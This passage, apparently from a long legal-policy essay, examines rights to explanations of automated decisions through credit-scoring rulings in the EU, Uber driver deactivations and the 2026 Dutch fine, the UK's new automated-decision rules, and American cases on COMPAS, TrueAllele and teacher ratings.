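The Court dealt separately with the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone operator's refusal. If the bureau had withheld the profile it prepared for the operator, she could obtain it as part of her personal data. The bureau would also have to explain why the profile differed from the result it had reported to her.

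The Court ruled that a bureau cannot make the final decision to withhold an explanation because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. The bureau must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

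### Whether CK can check the explanation

The Court combined the Vienna court's question about verification with the questions about content and never answered it separately. It said that the general right of access in Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct, but the Vienna court had asked about checking the explanation. The false formula in the example above uses correct data about the applicant, so she could not discover that the formula was false by inspecting her file.

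CK has a stronger claim to some items on the expert's list than to others. She can certainly have her own data. She has a good argument for the values she received and the intervals, because without them it is hard to understand how the bureau used her data. Her claim to the formula is less certain. The Court said that a formula alone is not enough, which leaves open whether she could demand it along with a readable explanation, but it also quoted official guidelines under which companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The Court did not say whether the bureau had to give anyone the comparison scores. The procedure for protected information applies to information that the company has to provide under Article 15(1)(h), so it may not apply to the comparison scores if that article doesn't cover them.

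In practice, someone other than the person affected will have to check the explanation. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain the information they need for their tasks, so an authority could rerun the calculation for CK and for others. A court can also appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. This arrangement has advantages, because few people could test a scoring formula and the other people on the list have an interest in keeping their finances private. But the person affected must first persuade an authority or a court to look, and the judgment does not require either to test an explanation that seems to be in order. CK had a reason to ask because the bureau had sent her a good score along with a refusal. She would not have had that reason if the bureau had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal.

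### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

The Court's suggestion about changes in the data closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. They intended these explanations to go beyond what the GDPR then seemed to require, without forcing companies to reveal the inner workings of their models.

Their method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired result. Let x be the person's actual data, x′ an altered version, f the model's score and y′ the score she needs. A computer looks for the x′ that minimises

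λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the score for the altered data is far from the target, and the second measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The computer increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. To compare changes in dollars with changes in years, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies among people in the data, then add up the results.

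The hypothetical applicant needs 12 more points to pass. Suppose that time in the job typically varies by 2 years and the number of missed payments by 1. The table shows the distance to four counterfactuals, first if incomes typically vary by $8,000 and then if they vary by $20,000.

| She would have been approved with | Distance if incomes vary by $8,000 | Distance if incomes vary by $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
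| An income of $64,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| No missed payments | 2 | 2 |
| One missed payment and an income of $54,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Nine years in the job | 3 | 3 |

All four statements are true of the model. The nearest statement in the first data set mentions a missed payment, while the nearest in the second mentions only her income. Only the one about the missed payment would prompt her to check her credit file.

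True counterfactuals would not expose the false formula either. Under that formula, she would also pass with no missed payments (scoring 52) or with an income of $64,000 (scoring 50). The lender could correctly tell her both of these things, and she would never learn that it had counted her years in the job.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines whether such statements give people grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. The two philosophers separate this from advice on how to get a better decision next time, and argue that one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Useful advice is about things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. A search for the smallest practical change leaves out traits she cannot change, such as race, sex or age, and evidence of discrimination is usually about those traits.

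Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the company's measure, but Kenji should be able to rely on the statement about his race. The company has no incentive to provide it, and the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this kind of selective disclosure "explanation hacking". Wachter and colleagues had themselves cautioned that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

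Checking every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes a lot of work. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as single ones, and the number of tests roughly doubles with each characteristic added. Even the right counterfactual may not be enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for service jobs after personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he also needed to show that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant might have none.

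Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. This would help against selective disclosure, since the hypothetical applicant could ask about nine years in the job and discover that it mattered. But it would also bring back the trade-secret problem. If the lender returned exact scores, anyone who guessed that the formula only adds and subtracts could work out the whole formula from four well-chosen queries. The applicant would also have to trust that the query page runs the same model the lender used to refuse her.

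Credit bureaus have a more basic difficulty with this form of explanation. Dun & Bradstreet could tell CK how a different address would have changed her score, but not necessarily whether she would then have got the phone contract, because it may not know the operator's pass mark.

### The Austrian and German rulings of 2026

Later disputes have largely concerned who may ask for an explanation. On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, ruled on a man's request to a credit bureau. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and companies of this kind may automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The lower court had considered this sufficient because the score was generally a deciding factor. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the right to an explanation requires an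 actual automated decision that significantly affected the person, not just the possibility that someone used the score against him, and the lower court had not established whether there was such a decision.

This puts people in a difficult position, because banks and shops seldom reveal how much weight they gave to a score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first. In October 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a table of the scores it had given its customers over the previous year, with a rating for each type of data. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in reports to the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the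 weights of the criteria that affected his score most.

SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. Like the Austrian court, the federal court held that people can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding about a contract with them. But it made such reliance much easier to prove. A claimant needs to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. According to Pfitzer, six higher regional courts had been stricter with claimants.

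The federal court also found SCHUFA's 2023 letters inadequate. A list of data types with ratings from "++" downwards is not enough. Once the right to an explanation applies, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the types of data against each other, and it must address obvious puzzles such as the widely varying scores. SCHUFA had argued in general terms that this would reveal its protected algorithm, but the court rejected that argument in its written reasons, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. SCHUFA can still ask a court or authority to protect particular information. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court must still decide how detailed the explanation has to be.

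The German court read the right narrowly in two respects. First, it held that SCHUFA does not owe anyone a complex formula, whereas the European court had said only that a formula would not be a sufficient explanation. The difference matters to someone who wants to check a score. Second, it held that the GDPR gives people no right to be told how scientifically sound a score is. SCHUFA could therefore explain faithfully how it produced a score without saying how well such scores predict anything.

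Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can examine the calculation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, this reduces a right of democratic control to a tool for limiting damage. The criticism seems fair for weights and ratings, but less so for errors in the data, because anyone can ask for a copy of their file at any time and have mistakes corrected. The score itself may be harder to correct. A regional court in Bavaria, LG Landshut (2025), held that a SCHUFA score is a value judgment and by its nature cannot be "incorrect". That was a first-instance decision, and the case went to the appeal court in Munich.

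SCHUFA has since replaced the disputed model. According to Blasek (2025), the old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, while the new score uses twelve disclosed criteria. SCHUFA says it began moving towards transparency in 2022, before either European judgment, so the judgments may not have prompted the change. Still, a bureau that expects to have to explain its scores has a good reason to prefer a model it can explain.

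### The AI Act and the new consumer credit rules

Two newer laws cover some decisions that the GDPR right misses. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, applies when lenders use automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay. Neither law requires the decision to be fully automated, so a company cannot avoid them simply by having an employee approve the result. Employee involvement does matter under the GDPR, and Uber relied on it in arguing that the right did not cover decisions about its drivers.

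| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, including a credit bureau whose score was decisive | The organisation that used the AI system to decide | The lender |
| Human involvement | Decision must be solely automated | Human may decide on the basis of the system's output | Human may decide |
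| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It may add most where a bank employee sees a credit score but makes the final decision. An explanation of the system's role would have to cover how much the employee relied on the score.

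The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns the chapter that classifies and regulates these systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right appears to have formally started on time. However, people probably cannot make much use of it before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until then.

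The Consumer Credit Directive goes further than the other two on what happens after the explanation. The consumer can give the lender her own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026) and apply them from 20 November 2026. Germany's new provision on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, took effect the same day.

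The lender conducts the review itself, and the directive does not entitle the consumer to see the formula or other people's scores to check the lender's answer. CK probably would not have been entitled even to this review, because the directive's definition of a credit agreement excludes continuing services that people pay for in instalments as they receive them, which include most phone contracts.

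## Uber drivers removed by software and the claim of human review

Under the GDPR, a company can avoid explaining its software by showing that a person made the decision. Uber relied on this when it removed drivers from its app for alleged fraud. The outcome of the drivers' lawsuits in Amsterdam depended on whether people had made those decisions, as Uber claimed. The courts did not have to decide how well the software detected fraud.

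### From a flag to a lost account

Uber drivers find passengers through its app, so they immediately lose that income if Uber deactivates their account. In the fraud cases, the process began with ERAF, a program that applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. ERAF might flag drivers for "cancellation fraud" if they repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time. Other flags were for taking needless detours that raised the fare, or accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

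Uber said the flag then went to its risk team in Kraków, Poland. Under the team's protocols, employees had to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first court case, adds that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low ratings from passengers. Uber blocked some of these drivers temporarily and removed others permanently.

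Four drivers challenged their removal for fraud. Uber had told each of them that the decision was final, but it described the suspicious behaviour to only one. It told the others only that they had committed fraud. A driver who had cancelled five rides because the passengers never appeared could have explained this if accused of cancellation fraud, but he would have had no reason to mention those rides if accused only of fraud.

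### The district court accepts Uber's account

Uber said publicly that it had deactivated the drivers "only" after manual reviews by a specialist team, according to HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*. It told the Amsterdam District Court the same, and in March 2021 the court accepted this without testing it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the risk team. The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated and that Uber did not have to explain the software's logic. But it ordered Uber to hand over some of the data behind two of the suspensions, according to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*.

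Drivers for Ola, a competing ride-hailing company, did better in the same court that month. Ola's system automatically deducted money from a driver's pay when it classed a ride as invalid. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand the deductions and check whether they were correct and lawful. Gellert and his co-authors knew of no earlier European judgment that had recognised a right to such an explanation. The Uber drivers were not entitled to one, even though they had lost their accounts and not just part of their pay, because Uber said that employees had reviewed their cases.

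A month later the same court published the opposite decision for another group of drivers. It treated their removals as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. This was a default judgment, given without a defence from Uber. In both cases the court relied on an undisputed description of Uber's procedure, so neither decision is good evidence of what happened in Kraków.

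Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the groups supporting the drivers objected that they had to prove that a decision was automated before they could demand transparency. This is a serious difficulty because only Uber had the records of what its employees did.

### What the appeal court looked for

In its ruling of 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected much more from Uber. It started with Uber's own privacy statement, which said that the company made automated decisions when deactivating people it had identified as fraudsters. Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that the court also considered the vague wording of the messages to drivers. An employee who had really studied a driver's trips could presumably have said which ones looked fraudulent.

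Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or heard their side. The trade publication TaxiPoint reports that Uber also did not make clear how qualified the employees were. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

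The court reached a different result for the driver who had received specific reasons. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible that a human had really intervened, so Uber did not have to explain the software to this driver. An interview is better evidence of human review than an unsupported statement about a team in Kraków, but it does not prove that the interviewer was able or willing to overrule the flag.

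The court treated the three removals as fully automated largely because of what Uber had failed to show. Someone in Kraków may still have opened the files, and better records might have supported Uber's account or refuted it more directly.

### What Uber had to disclose, and the penalties

The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight they had "at an aggregate level", meaning in general terms rather than as exact coefficients. Uber argued that the information would help fraudsters and competitors. According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court considered a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate, because Uber could protect its trade secrets while disclosing some of the information. The ruling came almost two years before the Court of Justice addressed the same questions in the Vienna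 credit case.

However, the court limited the right to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš points out that the Dutch text of Article 15 can also be read as covering partly automated decisions, and he finds the court's reliance on the English and French versions unconvincing. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers that approach because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes.

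Uber did not comply with the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had only supplied more information about a human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model, and refused to cap the penalties.

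### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. The fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

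The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber used fully automated decisions to temporarily deactivate drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, and to deactivate drivers with low ratings both temporarily and permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to the "complete absence" of human intervention in these decisions. That goes further than the appeal court's finding of a symbolic review, but the court had considered permanent removals for fraud, in which Uber said the Kraków team took part. The AP's finding on fraud covers only temporary deactivations.

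The trade publication PPC Land reports that the AP also found Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. A notice that an account is closed does not meet the duty to give meaningful information about the logic and consequences of the processing. A driver who did not know the decision was automated also had no reason to ask for human review.

Uber is appealing. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, gives the company's answer:

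- It has never automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings.
- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it did not make them permanent without human review.
- Few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings.
- Its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions.
- The fine is disproportionate.

Uber also describes the practices as historic (Gilbert, 2026, *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*). The AP agrees that the conduct has stopped.

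DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports the first point differently. It says Uber "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which would imply that Uber once did. But DutchNews cites Uber's statement to Reuters, so Sterling's "never" is probably closer to what the company said.

Uber's answer doesn't address much of the finding on temporary blocks. A suspension's length affects how much a driver lost, but not whether a person was involved in the decision. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't include drivers whom Uber temporarily blocked for suspected fraud. The two sides directly contradict each other only on permanent removals for low ratings. If Uber's account of those removals is true, it should benefit from having to produce review records for only a small number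 of drivers.

### Why "a human decided" needs proof

When a company says that a human made a decision, it is giving an explanation that can determine whether it owes any other. If a court accepts this explanation, the person affected loses the right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the software worked, and so loses the information most likely to show that the explanation was false. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to say that a human decided, and few outsiders can check whether this is true. American health insurers accused of letting software refuse treatment have similarly answered that doctors made the decisions.

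The claim of human review can also be literally true and still mislead. Suppose two employees receive 200 fraud flags a day, see only the software's conclusion, and confirm every one. The company can truthfully say that two people approved each removal, but an explanation that credits the decision to their judgment is unfaithful, because the outcome would have been the same without them.

European guidelines already require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2025 draft guidance, the AP added that reviewers must use this authority when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land. But even conscientious reviewers may contribute little. Biber argues that people can detect only obvious failures in such systems and tend to defer to the software's output.

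Better evidence would be a log of who opened each file, what information they saw, how long they spent on it and how often they overruled the software. The rate of overruling is hard to interpret alone, since reviewers would rarely disagree with very accurate software. To address this, a company could mix in some cases it knows to be innocent and count how many the reviewers clear. If reviewers confirm these false flags too, their approval of the software's real flags is worth very little.

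Courts could also change who has to produce the evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in the four SCHUFA cases by presuming a score was decisive when an adverse decision came around the same time. A similar presumption would suit deactivations that closely follow a software flag. The driver would need only the deactivation notice and some evidence of the flag, and the company could rebut the presumption with its logs.

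### The British test of meaningful involvement

Several of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in Britain, which has since adopted different rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* reports that on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The new articles do not apply to decisions made before that date.

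The official text, which still carries the EU title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict someone's behaviour. Profiling would count against a review like the one in Kraków, because the appeal court classed Uber's fraud detection as profiling. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

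If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22C requires the company to give the person information about it. The person must also be able to comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. The article does not specify how detailed the information must be, although ministers can add requirements. They can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Such a rule could simplify disputes, but it could also exempt a category of decisions without anyone checking what the reviewers do.

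The British rules also change what a company risks by admitting that no human took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU regulation prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, so the admission can expose a company to a fine like Uber's. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the British approach as permission with safeguards: most companies can now let software decide alone if they provide the safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. That should make it easier for a company to be honest about automation. However, a company that claims meaningful human involvement still avoids the duties in Article 22C, and the new articles do not specify who must prove the claim.

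## Risk scores, forensic software and teacher ratings before American courts

The Amsterdam cases depended on whether a person had made the decision. In Wisconsin, a judge had clearly sentenced Eric Loomis to prison, and the dispute was about a secret risk score that the judge had read first. The United States has no general right to an explanation like the one in the GDPR, so people who challenge such software usually rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which bars the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure.

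### The risk score at Eric Loomis's sentencing

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a background report that included Loomis's results from COMPAS, then sold by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

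The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not have known how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

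In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered three due process arguments. Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check his COMPAS score because the formula was a trade secret. The court answered that he could check his criminal record and the answers on his form. He then argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS describes groups. The court thought this would be a serious problem if the score had decided the case, but the judge had other information. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that including sex makes the score more accurate, since men and women reoffend at different rates, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

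The first answer covers only the data. Loomis could have found out if someone else's conviction had been attributed to him, but he had no way to tell if the formula gave a correctly recorded conviction too much weight.

The court upheld the sentence and limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider the scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every background report that includes the scores must carry written warnings:

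- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin.
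- Its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that a defendant's score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court itself had not understood COMPAS well enough. The lawyers could tell the justices little about how it worked, and the majority had declined Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

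The ruling also rests on an explanation that nobody can test. The sentencing judge first listed the risk assessment among his reasons and later said that it had made no difference. Both statements can be true, since each of several reasons may be enough to justify the same sentence. But nobody can check what sentence he would have given without the score, and the supreme court accepted his word that other factors supported the one he gave.

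### Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearing

In 2016, a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. Rodríguez discovered that a prison officer had answered one of the questions on his COMPAS form incorrectly. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show how much the wrong answer had raised his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. He had to argue for parole in spite of the score, and he eventually succeeded and went home in May 2017. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who described his case in the *New York Times* that year, thought he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine the calculation.

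Rodríguez did not necessarily need to know COMPAS's weights. If the prison had corrected the answer and run COMPAS again, the new score would have shown how much the error had changed his score, without revealing the formula.

The number of inputs behind a COMPAS risk score is disputed. Rudin counted more than 130 when she estimated how many COMPAS forms contain mistakes. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, stated in 2018 that the risk scores use only six, and that most of the questions concern needs such as housing or treatment. At Rudin's error rate of 1% per entry, six entries would mean mistakes in about 6% of forms instead of more than half. The share could be higher than 6%, because a single input may combine several answers.

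### How COMPAS treats race

The people who criticised COMPAS also had to explain it from the outside. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the Wisconsin court cited this investigation two months later. ProPublica compared the scores with who was arrested again within two years:

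| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows, which show that COMPAS's mistakes fell more heavily on black defendants. Northpointe emphasised the third, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, so it considered the scores fair.

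All three rows can be true because the groups had different rearrest rates, about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Of every 1,000 black defendants, 514 were rearrested, and COMPAS had rated 72% of them, or 370, medium or high risk. If those 370 are 63% of all black defendants with that rating, another 217 had the rating but were not rearrested. Those 217 are 45% of the 486 black defendants who were not rearrested. The same calculation for white defendants gives 143 of the 606 who were not rearrested, or 24%.

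These figures describe COMPAS's results, not how it produced them. ProPublica also fitted its own statistical model to the scores. After allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later rearrest, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely to receive one for violent reoffending. ProPublica acknowledged that race was not one of COMPAS's questions, but many readers took the result to mean that the score depended on race in some hidden way.

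Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They argued that ProPublica's model imitated COMPAS poorly, chiefly because it handled age incorrectly. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. For example, a hypothetical score that depends only on age might give 26-year-olds a 7 and 44-year-olds a 3. If three quarters of the black defendants in the middle band are 26 and the rest are 44, while the proportions are reversed for white defendants, the average scores are 6 and 4. A model that uses the bands instead of exact ages will show a two-point effect of race, even though the score does not depend on race.

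Rudin and her co-authors plotted raw COMPAS scores against age to estimate its real effect. At each age, hardly anyone scored below a certain floor, which fell steeply among young adults and more gently later on, whereas Northpointe's published description implied a straight line. The researchers took this floor to be the contribution of age and subtracted it from each score. They then found that race hardly helped to predict the remainder once they knew a person's criminal history. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

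That careful conclusion doesn't clear COMPAS. Rudin and her co-authors did not have the formula either, and their data lacked many of the survey answers. They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores for violence. Those scores might result from typing errors or from the formula itself.

Their criticism means that ProPublica's 45% and 77% are not evidence of how COMPAS works internally, but the error rates in the table do not depend on any imitation model. Rudin and her co-authors objected to those rates separately, because a simple model that uses only age produces similar disparities. The disparities can therefore arise without race as an input. Even so, a black defendant who did not reoffend was about twice as likely to get a worrying score as a white defendant who did not reoffend.

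### The source code in State v. Pickett

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett and another man with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that samples from two guns and a ski mask did not meet the criteria for traditional DNA analysis. Prosecutors had them analysed with TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program, which identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the mask and one of the guns. His lawyers wanted to examine the software itself.

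Such samples often mix DNA from several people, in amounts so small that parts of a person's profile are missing. TrueAllele considers many combinations of profiles that could have produced the mixture and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead.

A ratio of a million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. The size of the ratio can decide a case. If the other evidence only narrows the search to 100,000 equally likely people, a ratio of a million makes the odds about ten to one that the suspect contributed, while a ratio of 10,000 makes them about ten to one that he did not.

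At a 2019 hearing, Cybergenetics' co-founder Mark Perlin testified that the source code of the company's program, about 170,000 lines, was a trade secret. The trial judge refused the defence access, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had written a brief supporting access, explains in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) that an independent expert could now examine the code before the court decided whether to admit the evidence. New Jersey then admitted scientific evidence in criminal cases only if the relevant scientists generally accepted the method, and the court thought it couldn't judge the program's reliability without that examination.

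Validation studies already existed, in which a laboratory typically mixes DNA from known people, runs the program, and counts how often it gives contributors a high ratio and everyone else a low one. The defence argued that such studies would miss several kinds of fault. If the program reports a ratio of a million for a contributor when the correct figure is 10,000, the result still counts as a success because both ratios are high. The code may also depart from the method its developers published, or contain a step that matters only for unusual mixtures that no study included.

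Problems found in two earlier programs supported these arguments. An expert who read the code of New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool found a function, undisclosed by the city's laboratory, that discarded data under certain conditions. In Australia, a coding error in a program called STRmix affected the figures in 60 cases. Judge Fasciale wrote in *Pickett* that "software is not immune from error", as Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports.

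Developers and prosecutors objected. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the court within two weeks to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. The maker of STRmix (2021) complained that several of the briefs had misdescribed its program. In a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey wrote that the amount of testing on samples with known contributors "truly speaks for itself", and that most of the defence experts had never tried STRmix.

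Their case for testing is stronger than the defence allowed. A good study can also check the size of the ratios. If the program is right, a ratio of about 1,000 should turn up 1,000 times as often for people who contributed to a mixture as for people who did not. Laboratories can test larger ratios by making millions of comparisons with artificial profiles. Reading the code, by contrast, may expose a mistake without showing whether it ever changes a result.

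But a validation study measures how the program performs on average across the mixtures in the study. Pickett needed to know whether the program had worked on the samples from the mask and the gun. An expert with the code can look for steps that those samples would trigger and test them. The published method is also an explanation of the program, and accurate results on test samples don't prove that the program follows it. A court can limit the commercial risk by ordering the expert to keep the code secret. The review seems a modest requirement, given that Pickett faced a murder charge.

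### Teacher ratings that nobody could recompute

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that uses a secret calculation to estimate how much a teacher's pupils improved on standardised tests compared with other pupils. Education Week (2017) reports that these scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and that the district could dismiss teachers because of them. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

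In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the argument that the teacher ratings were too poor a measure to be constitutional. A public employer's policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and he found that the ratings had one. However, he allowed the claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial.

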